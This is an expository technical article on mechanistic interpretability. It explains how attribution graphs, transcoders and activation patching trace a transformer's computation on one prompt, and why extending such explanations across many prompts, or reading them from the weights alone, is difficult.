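# From attribution graphs for one prompt to circuits read from a transformer's weights

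## What it means to explain one input and what it means to explain a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal parts of trained neural networks compute their outputs. Most recent work in the field concerns language models, which take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Explanations in the field differ in how many inputs they cover. A *local explanation* describes how a model produced its output on one input. A *global explanation* describes a mechanism that should hold across a stated range of inputs, including inputs the researcher has not examined.

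In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, a version of the prompt "36+59=" and traced which internal parts led to the answer 95. Several paths ran in parallel. One used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Others used the rough size of the two numbers to place the sum near 92. Together, these paths favour 95. This is a local explanation because it covers one prompt. It doesn't show what the model does with 41+27, or whether the model has any single way of adding two-digit numbers. Answering those questions would require a global explanation.

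Researchers disagree on the global explanation of addition. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier work into two main camps. One holds that language models use a real algorithm, such as the "Clock", which places numbers on a helix and adds them by trigonometry. The other holds that models reach correct answers through a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules that each narrow the answer down. Measuring how often a model adds correctly won't show which camp is right. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that more than one strategy works when each number fits in a single token. It also found that the representations a model learns vary with the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights during training.

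### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's *embedding*, in a matrix $W_E$. The embedding is the initial value of the *residual stream*, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

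MLP layers and attention layers both add to the residual stream. An *MLP layer* (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions. Each attention layer has several *attention heads*, which run in parallel and move information from one position to another. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the residual vector into *logits*, one score per token in the vocabulary. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total to produce probabilities.

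Attention heads need a closer look, because fixed and changing quantities mix inside them. Textbooks describe a head with four matrices, which produce queries, keys, values and an output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that the four matter only through two products:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

Write $x_i$ for the residual vector at position $i$. Leaving aside a constant scaling factor and the treatment of position, the head scores how strongly position $i$ should attend to an earlier or equal position $j$ by

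$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j.$$

A softmax over $j$ turns these scores into the *attention pattern* $A_{ij}$, a set of weights that sum to one for each $i$. The head then adds to the stream at position $i$ the vector

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j.$$

The QK matrix therefore controls where a head attends, and the OV matrix controls what it moves from there. Both matrices are fixed after training, but the model computes the attention pattern $A$ anew for each input, from residual vectors that depend on the input.

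| Part | What training fixes | What the model recomputes on each input |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding and unembedding | $W_E$, $W_U$ | residual stream, logits |
| Attention head | $W_{QK}$, $W_{OV}$ | scores $s_{ij}$, attention pattern $A$ |
| MLP layer | input and output matrices | neuron activations |
| Normalization before each layer | learned scale and offset | the number that divides the residual vector |

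Anyone who hopes to explain a model from its weights has only the middle column to work with. Behaviour comes from both columns.

### Features and the tools that extract them

Neurons are mostly poor units for an explanation, because a typical neuron is active on a mixture of unrelated things. Researchers usually attribute this to *superposition*, in which a network stores more features, or more circuits, than it has dimensions, so that they overlap. A *feature* here is a direction or learned unit that is active on few inputs and is meant to stand for one interpretable property, such as "this number ends in 6". A *circuit* is a set of features, or of larger parts like heads, together with the connections through which they produce some behaviour. A space of 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few features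 are active at any moment, the overlap rarely does much harm.

To pull features back out of superposition, researchers train a second, much wider network on the activations of the first. In a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), an encoder maps an activation vector $x$ to a long list of feature activations $a$, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. A *transcoder* has the same shape and a different target. It reads the input of an MLP layer and tries to reproduce that layer's output:

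$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert \text{target} - W_{\text{dec}}\, a \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot \text{sparsity penalty}(a),$$

where $\sigma$ is a threshold function that sets small values to zero, and the target is $x$ itself for the autoencoder and $\text{MLP}(x)$ for the transcoder. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) draws the same contrast: the autoencoder reconstructs activations, while the transcoder imitates what a layer does to its input. For circuits the difference matters a good deal. A transcoder can stand in for the MLP layer, so a researcher can follow a connection from feature to feature without having to pass through a block of uninterpretable neurons.

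Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder* as a substitute for the model's MLPs. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%. Any statement about "the model's features" is therefore first a statement about the transcoder. How closely the transcoder matches the model is a separate question from how many inputs an explanation covers.

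### What a claim ranges over

Interpretability papers make claims of at least three kinds, often in neighbouring sentences and in much the same words:

- (a) On this input, this part had this effect.
- (b) Over this distribution of inputs, this part has this role.
- (c) The weights alone imply this behaviour, for any input.

Researchers support a claim about a single input by intervening on one run of the model. To support a claim about a distribution, they need many inputs and need to state which ones. A claim about the weights alone should follow from algebra on fixed matrices, without any inputs. Local explanations consist of single-input claims. Global explanations can rest on claims about a distribution or claims about the weights alone, and the difference between the two is large.

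The addition prompt shows how little a single-input claim implies about a distribution. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6" on the prompt 36+59, by flipping the sign of their activation, and the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit survived, and the final digit was the one that 9+9 would give. It is tempting to extract a rule from this: knock out one operand's last digit and the model doubles the other one. By that rule, suppressing "ends in 9" should yield 92, because 6+6 is 12. The model answered 91. The first result was a true statement about one intervention, and the obvious generalization failed without even leaving the prompt. (Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numerology.)

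Labels for features can fail in the same way, but less visibly. One feature in the addition circuit is active on 36+59 and pushes the model towards answers ending in 5. It could be active whenever the operands end in 6 and 9, or whenever the sum ends in 5, and this prompt fits both roles equally well. Testing 37+58 would distinguish them, because it has the same answer but its operands end in different digits. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled features only from samples of ordinary text, they mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature. They corrected the label by plotting each feature's activity on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with both numbers between 0 and 99. The plot describes the feature completely on that domain, but few domains can be listed in full. Nobody can list every request that a model might refuse, so a claim about the role of a "refusal" feature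 will always rest on a sample.

The same problem occurs outside arithmetic. A standard test case is indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Franco (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, extracted a separate circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model. The circuits fell into well-defined clusters. Attention heads received systematically different signals in different clusters, which Franco interprets as distinct mechanisms for finding the right name. A researcher who studied only one prompt would have described one of these mechanisms and might well have assumed it was the only circuit for the task.

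How well a circuit generalizes can depend on which prompts were used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for two circuits that would both be called circuits for indirect object identification. The circuit found on prompts that introduce the recipient first ("Mary and John") scored 0.87 on that word order but only 0.54 on the reverse. The circuit found on the reverse order scored 0.94 on that order and 0.93 on recipient-first prompts.

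Saying that a part of a model has a role in a task also suggests that the part is there *for* that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested this across six tasks and five models. Circuits built from whole attention heads and MLP blocks were highly consistent within most tasks, and removing them hurt performance. But they were not specific to their tasks, since removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy by about as much as removing the task's own. Circuits built from single neurons were more specific but much less consistent. So the claim "these heads perform task X" may be right that the model needs the heads for task X and still be misleading if it suggests that they are specific to that task.

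A claim about a distribution also doesn't establish what happened on one input. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, object that most methods recover circuits for a capability but don't explain why the model answered a specific question as it did. They call the capability circuits "global", which is reasonable as a contrast with a single query, though these circuits may cover only inputs that follow one sentence template.

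An explanation phrased in terms of weights often depends on data too, so it isn't of the weights-only kind. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sought a short description of when a single weight matters, meaning the inputs on which deleting it changes the model's predictions. They tested the descriptions on held-out text. Their claim about a weight covers the whole training distribution, and whether it is true depends on that data.

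### Reading a network as a program

The hope of explaining a network from its weights alone is old for this field. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) proposed looking for meaningful algorithms in the weights of image-recognition networks, on the premise that interpretable circuits connect the features inside them. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compared a network to a compiled program, with the weights as its assembly instructions. Elhage and colleagues extended the comparison to transformers and described their aim as something like turning a binary back into source code. This aim is attractive because a programmer who understands a function knows what it will do on inputs that nobody has tried.

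Reading a mechanism from the weights works perfectly for one transformer, a model with no layers described by Elhage and colleagues. It embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it. Its logits are the entries of the matrix $W_U W_E$, which has one column for each possible current token. That matrix is the entire model, so a token's column gives the model's prediction after that token in any text. With training, the matrix should come to approximate how often each token follows each other token.

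In a transformer with one layer, $W_U W_E$ is only one term in the sum that produces the logits. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Among the direct connections from the token "IN" to the logits, the largest points to "utions". Because these connections come from a product of two fixed matrices, the direct path adds more to the score of "utions" than to that of any other token whenever "IN" is the current token. Yet "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. When the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the attention and MLP paths lower the score of "utions" so much that the large weight barely affects the final probabilities, and the model correctly predicts "E".

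## What an attribution graph or a patching experiment shows about one prompt

Researchers explain a model's behaviour on a single prompt in two main ways. They can change something inside the model and see what happens to the output, as in activation patching, or they can split the computation into parts and calculate how much each part contributed, as in attribution graphs. Researchers then use a form of patching to check the attribution graphs.

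### Activation patching

To patch an activation, a researcher overwrites it during a run of the model and measures how the output changes. Take a toy network that scores the answer "Paris" by the larger of two internal activations, $s = \max(u, v)$. Patching $u$ on some prompt takes four steps:

1. Run the network on the prompt and record the score.
2. Choose a replacement value for $u$. Common choices are zero, the average of $u$ over many texts, and the value of $u$ on a different prompt.
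3. Run the network on the original prompt again, overwrite $u$ with the replacement, and let the network compute everything downstream as usual.
4. Subtract the new score from the old one.

Here are three such experiments on the same network:

| Prompt | $u$ | $v$ | Replacement for $u$ | Score before | Score after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| P | 4 | 1 | 3 (from a related prompt) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
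| Q | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

All three measurements are correct. On prompt Q, patching $u$ does nothing because $v$ alone keeps the score at 4, and a researcher who tested only Q might conclude that $u$ plays no part in the answer. On prompt P, the effect is three times as large with one replacement value as with the other. The effect is therefore a function of both the prompt $x$ and the replacement $r$:

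$$\text{effect}(x, r) = s(x) - s(x;\, u \leftarrow r).$$

The statement "$u$ contributes 3 to the score" is incomplete without both. In practice, $u$ may also never be zero, in which case patching it to zero puts the network in a state that no real prompt produces. Ameisen and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues, who found that common scores for circuits are highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices about how to remove a component.

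Patching shows that an activation mattered, but not what it represents or how its effect reached the output. Researchers can search for a circuit by patching many components in turn, but each step requires another run of the model. A variant called attribution patching takes less compute because it approximates the effects with gradients. Neither method usually produces a set of interpretable units with a linear weight on each connection, which is what Ameisen and colleagues wanted.

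### From a transcoder to a model of one run

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) supplies the units. Write $x^\ell$ for the residual vector at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for the output of that layer's MLP. The CLT computes feature activations $a^\ell$ and a reconstruction $\hat{y}^\ell$ of the MLP output:

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

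JumpReLU is the threshold function, and the sum runs over all layers up to $\ell$ because features also write to later layers. Training minimizes

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\big),$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ joins all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors into one long vector, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants chosen in advance. The second term penalizes active features.

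Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest Haiku CLT had more active features per token and still had a larger error.

Replacing every MLP with its reconstruction gives a *replacement model*. Its attention layers run as usual, and errors made in early layers feed into later ones. With the largest CLT, its most likely next token matched that of the original 18-layer model on 50% of test prompts. To filter out trivial predictions, Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, so the 50% isn't an estimate for ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict.

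A substitute that disagrees with the model half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular output. So for each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model*, which makes three further changes:

- It uses the attention patterns from the original model's run on that prompt, as constants.
- It does the same with the normalization denominators, the numbers that divide the residual vector before each layer.
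- At every layer and position, it adds the CLT's error on that prompt, $e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$, to the reconstruction.

On that prompt, every activation and logit now matches the original model exactly. This match is not evidence that the features are good, because a CLT with random weights would also match exactly, with the error terms making up the difference.

### Edges and pruning

The attribution graph describes the local replacement model. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has weight

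$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the linear connection between them on this prompt. (The arrow distinguishes an edge from the attention pattern $A_{ij}$.) Written out for a source at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, and a target feature at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$,

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^\top J_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}.$$

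The matrix $J$ sums all the linear routes from the source's position to the target's. A route that stays in the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, and a step through an attention head multiplies it by $A_{ij} W_{OV}$. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the sum over $\ell$ has only one term, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* uses this form.

Suppose $s$ has activation 5 and reaches $t$ through one head, which gives the source position an attention weight of 0.6. If the product of decoder vector, OV matrix and encoder vector is 0.5, the edge from $s$ to $t$ has weight $5 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.5$. If an embedding adds 1 and an error node adds 0.5, the total input to $t$ is 3, and half of it comes from $s$. If the threshold of $t$ is 2, $t$ is active. The input to every feature in the graph can be broken down this way, because the thresholds inside the features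 are the only nonlinearities left.

Part of $w_{s \to t}$ doesn't depend on the prompt. When both features are at the same position, the direct route through the residual stream has a fixed strength, called a virtual weight. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already used single-layer transcoders to separate circuits into input-dependent and input-invariant parts.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges so that those entering each node sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $M$. A path's influence is the product of its edges, so two edges of 0.5 and 0.4 give an influence of 0.2. Adding up paths of every length gives

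$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I.$$

The pruning algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold, while the share of behaviour explained falls by about 20%. Completeness is the share of input to the influential nodes that doesn't come from error terms or pruned nodes. On one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while a looser setting left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. Because the algorithm uses absolute values, two strong paths that cancel each other still count as influential.

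After pruning, people have to interpret what is left. For example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its initial letter in the right place, and these in turn promote "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues grouped them by hand into one "supernode", since only the initial D mattered here. They tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered all the cases they needed. The simplified diagrams that readers usually see therefore depend partly on human judgement, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams capture.

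### Checking the graph against the model

The local replacement model could reach the same output as the original by a different mechanism. To check for this, researchers perturb features in the original model and compare the results with what the graph predicts. On the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for each word, which suppressed the features for that word's initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features for "say DA".

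This is activation patching with $-a_s$ as the replacement value, so its results depend on the prompt and on that value. Setting features to zero often changed the output too little, so Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to use negative multiples of the original activation. They suspect that their perturbations capture only part of each mechanism.

Some of these confirmations are also nearly guaranteed. The experiments hold attention patterns fixed, as the graph does. If the graph has a direct edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will almost certainly reduce B, because the edge and the experiment measure nearly the same linear quantity. The informative result is whether the effect continues from B to C and on to the output. Ameisen and colleagues also tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and used the range with the largest effect, which biases the results in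 the graph's favour.

Broader tests of attribution graphs gave mixed results. One test removed every feature in the graph, one at a time, across 20 prompts and measured the effect on downstream features. The influence computed from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. A second test applied the same perturbations to the local replacement model and to the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a short chain of features in a graph is more trustworthy than a long one.

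### What the prompt fixes

Four kinds of quantity in the graph come from one run of the model, and each of them ties the graph to that prompt.

- Activations. Every edge out of a feature scales with $a_s$, and a feature that is silent on the prompt has no node at all. This can hide the cause of an output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that features for familiar people suppress. On a question about Michael Jordan, their silence is part of the explanation, but by default the graph omits them.
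- Attention patterns. In the numerical example above, suppose that on another prompt the head gives the source position a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.6. The edge falls from 1.5 to 0.25, the total input to $t$ falls to 1.75, and $t$ is silent. No feature or weight has changed. The graph also omits the reason why the head attended where it did. "National" has hardly any influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention patterns.
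- Normalization denominators. If the denominator before some layer is twice as large on another prompt, the same source feature delivers half as much input to the features there.
- Error terms. Each error is a vector measured on this prompt, and nothing in the graph predicts its value on the next one. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops at them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

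Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and diverges from it elsewhere. For example, the tangent to $x^2$ at $x = 3$ is $9 + 6(x - 3)$. It is exact at 3 and close at 3.1, but at 10 it gives 51 instead of 100. The comparison is useful but slightly overstates what the local replacement model guarantees. The model is only guaranteed to match the correct value at the original prompt, while a tangent also matches the slope at its point. Adding a constant error to the CLT's output doesn't correct how that output responds to a change in the input, so the model needs perturbation tests even for small changes around the original prompt.

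Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind later reviewed the method and called attribution graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms.

### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder can skip

A CLT feature can write to every later layer, which makes graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT replaced the chain with features in layer 1. If the chain is one signal that the model amplifies repeatedly, the shorter graph loses little. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT graph hides this interaction, and that the CLT is unfaithful to the extent that the original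 model works this way.

The problem is easier to see in a small network that researchers built by hand, so its mechanism is known. It has four inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and computes ($a$ XOR $b$) AND ($c$ XOR $d$), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is $+1$. The network does this in two steps. The first layer has four neurons: $\text{ReLU}(a-b-1)$, $\text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$ and the same pair for $c$ and $d$. The second layer adds their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies another ReLU. But only four of the 16 possible inputs make the expression true, so a CLT can have one first-layer feature for each of them that writes the final answer directly into the second layer's output. When the researchers trained a CLT on this network, it learned this kind of shortcut. Its reconstruction was perfect, and no second-layer feature was ever active.

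The sparsity penalty favors extending an existing feature to a later layer over representing the intermediate step with a separate feature. Suppose an active feature has one decoder vector of length 1. Adding a second vector of length 1, for a later layer, increases the length of the joined vector only to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while a separate feature in the later layer would add a new term to the penalty.

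In the discussion of this result, one critic argued that unfaithfulness is a problem only when it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing inputs other than $+1$ and $-1$. The reply was that faithfulness is a stronger requirement, since two different circuits can give the same output on every input, as two methods of multiplication do. In this toy case, a simple version of the shortcut fails even the critic's test. Its four features are $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ and the three variants that reverse the sign of $a-b$, of $c-d$ or of both. For $a=1.5$, $b=-1.5$ and $c=d=1$, the original network outputs 1 and the shortcut outputs 0.

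The evidence from real language models is suggestive but weaker, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 Small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had roughly equal numbers throughout. The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, recites the MIT software licence. In the CLT graph, the word "sell" seemed to come from memorized associations with early-layer features. The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Those features were also active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling", so they are unlikely to be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders.

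Standard scores wouldn't reveal this problem. Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs generally get higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders. The replacement score measures how much of the influence from input to output passes through features instead of through error nodes. A perfect shortcut has no error nodes, so it would score as well as a faithful circuit.

### Open tools in 2026

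Researchers outside the large laboratories can now build these graphs with circuit-tracer, an open library released by Anthropic, which has a browser interface hosted by the interpretability platform Neuronpedia. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, version 0.5.0 supports Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters with per-layer transcoders. It supports CLTs for fewer models, including Gemma-2 (2B), Llama-3.2 (1B) and GPT-OSS (20B). The default pruning thresholds are the same 80% and 98%.

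Training a new CLT still takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated about 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor for a 2-billion-parameter model, and about 3,844 hours for a larger CLT on a 9-billion-parameter model. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open library for training CLTs. It describes a CLT with 65,536 features per layer, trained on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours with eight H100s. It reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 across this model and GPT-2.

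Their graphs still freeze attention patterns. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026), Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced an alternative, graphs with separate nodes for attention. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University developed these nodes, which also list the pairs of features that led a head to attend to a position. Neuronpedia offered the graphs for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

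### Tracing a circuit that researchers already knew

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested whether a CLT would recover a mechanism in GPT-2 Small that other researchers had already studied. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna and colleagues had shown in 2023 that certain MLP neurons work together on this task, suppressing years before the starting year and promoting later ones. The CLT had 589,824 features, of which 79 were active on an average token, and it reached 59% token accuracy.

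Goodfire built the graph from the 1711 prompt alone and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely outputs. It then ran the same sentence with about 100 different starting years and measured which final years each feature promoted. Several features favoured larger numbers, but differently from the neurons. One of the most influential promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another contributed only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. Some features seemed irrelevant or even unhelpful. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it was most active just before the second half of pairs like "pros and cons". Another, ranked 14th of 137 by influence, promoted small numbers.

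The CLT yielded relevant features without the custom experiments that Hanna and colleagues needed, but the result looks more like a collection of special cases than a general comparison. This is partly because the features were chosen on a single prompt. A feature that works only near 11 will rank highly when the starting year is 11, and Goodfire expects other prompts to bring up similar features for other ranges. Goodfire suggests that combining feature scores over several prompts might remove these narrow features and leave a circuit closer to the one Hanna and colleagues described.

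## Combining the graphs of many prompts

Goodfire suggests combining feature scores over several prompts but doesn't specify how. If GPT-2 Small compares years using many narrow features, one for each small range, few of them will recur from one prompt to the next. A rule that keeps only recurring features will then discard the mechanism as well as the noise.

### Rules for merging

Take the attribution graphs of $n$ prompts. Write $A^{(p)}_{s \to t}$ for the weight of the edge from $s$ to $t$ on prompt $p$, and set it to zero where the graph has no such edge. One way to merge the graphs is to take the mean weight of each edge:

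$$\bar{A}_{s \to t} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{p} A^{(p)}_{s \to t}.$$

(Expected residual attribution, which comes up again under interference, is an average of this kind.)

Other rules count prompts instead of adding weights. Call an edge present on a prompt if its absolute weight exceeds some threshold $\tau$, and compute the share of prompts on which it is present:

$$f_{s \to t} = \frac{1}{n}\, \big|\{\, p : |A^{(p)}_{s \to t}| > \tau \,\}\big|.$$

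The union keeps every edge with $f > 0$, and the intersection keeps only edges with $f = 1$. A recurrence rule uses a cutoff in between, such as one half. Researchers can also merge nodes before edges, by grouping features that seem to play the same role and adding up the edges between groups.

Pruning makes graphs harder to combine because it can remove an edge from one prompt's graph and keep it in another's, even when the edge has the same weight in both. This happens when the first graph has stronger competing edges. Merging the graphs before pruning avoids the problem, but requires storing millions of edges per prompt.

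### Two small examples

Suppose feature C is active when its input exceeds 1.5, and features A and B can both supply that input. The table shows two possible cases.

| Case | Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative routes | A → C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Alternative routes | B → C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Joint cause | A → C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Joint cause | B → C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

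When A and B are alternative routes to C, A drives C on prompt 1 and B drives it on prompt 2. The union has both edges, the intersection has none, and the mean graph has both at half strength. When A and B act jointly, the union and the mean graph are the same, but removing A has a different effect. It leaves C with an input of 1 and turns it off on both prompts, whereas with alternative routes it turns C off only on prompt 1 and changes nothing on prompt 2. Someone with only the mean graph would predict that removing A always turns C off.

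In this example, $f$ separates the two cases, but it doesn't always. Take four prompts. In one scenario, A drives C on prompts 1 and 2, and B drives it on prompts 3 and 4. In another, A and B drive C together on prompts 1 and 2, and some other feature takes over on prompts 3 and 4. Both edges have $f = 1/2$ in both scenarios. To distinguish them, a researcher also needs to know how often A and B appear together. With three possible sources, pairs may not be enough either, and a merged graph that records every combination is hardly simpler than the original graphs. (Parameter decomposition has its own condition for when sets of parts can be merged.)

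Averaging can also hide a strong connection. Suppose feature D has activation 5 and reaches feature E through two attention heads. The fixed product of decoder, OV matrix and encoder is $+1$ for one head and $-1$ for the other. On prompt 1, the heads give D's position attention weights of 0.7 and 0.1, so the edge has weight $5 \times (0.7 - 0.1) = 3$. On prompt 2, the attention weights are swapped, and the edge has weight $-3$. The mean is 0, as if D and E had no connection. Averaging absolute values gives 3 but loses the sign, so reporting both averages makes sense.

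Alternative routes also occur in real models. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, on a sentence that begins "When Mary and John" and on the same sentence with "John and Mary". The answer is "Mary" both times. Earlier work by Marks and colleagues (2024) had estimated the effects of sparse-autoencoder features with attribution patching, which is approximate. Ge and colleagues avoided the approximation by using transcoders and fixed attention patterns, as attribution graphs do. (The "global" circuits in their title run from input to output, but still on one prompt.)

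The same attention heads were important in both sentences, and they matched the heads that earlier researchers had found, but the features were completely different. When "Mary" comes after "and", a feature for the entity following "and" lets later heads find her name. When she comes first, that feature doesn't help, and the model seems to rely on a feature for the main topic of the text. Intersecting the two circuits by head would therefore suggest a single circuit, while intersecting them by these features would leave almost nothing. Ge and colleagues compared the circuits without merging them. They call their reading of the features non-rigorous and warn that the analysis may not carry over to other inputs.

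### Matching nodes between prompts

A node in an attribution graph is a feature at a particular token position, and the same word can appear at different positions in different prompts. "Tower" is the third word in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" but the sixth in "The city where the Eiffel Tower stands is". A node-by-node comparison would treat the same "Tower" feature as two unrelated nodes.

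The usual solution is to track features and ignore positions, typically by adding up a feature's scores over all the positions where it is active. This loses information about where the model used the feature. Scores can also cancel within one prompt, as when a feature has an effect of $+2$ at one position and $-2$ at another.

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, describe a pooling rule that deals with both problems in its own way. Their main method edits a single fact in Gemma-2-2B, for instance moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. It then builds attribution graphs before and after the edit and looks for features whose role changed. Each node gets a score for the size of its change, which is never negative. To combine several phrasings of the same fact, the pooling rule works as follows:

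1. Within each prompt, add up a feature's scores over all positions to get $\Phi_i(p)$, and divide by that prompt's median.
2. Discard any feature that moved up on some prompts and down on others.
3. Combine the $m$ prompts with a power mean:

$$\text{pooled}_i = \Big( \frac{1}{m} \sum_p \Phi_i(p)^{\rho} \Big)^{1/\rho}.$$

The exponent $\rho$ determines how much recurrence counts. Suppose one feature scores 4 and 0 on two prompts, and another scores 2 on both. Both have an ordinary mean of 2. With $\rho = 1/2$, the pooled scores are 1 and 2, so the recurring feature ranks higher. With $\rho = 2$, they are about 2.8 and 2, so the feature with the single large score ranks higher. Friedman and Song offer both settings. The second step deletes a feature with opposite movements so that they don't cancel unnoticed, but this removes the feature even if both movements were real. Friedman and Song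 released the tool without evaluating it, so its rankings have not yet been tested on new phrasings.

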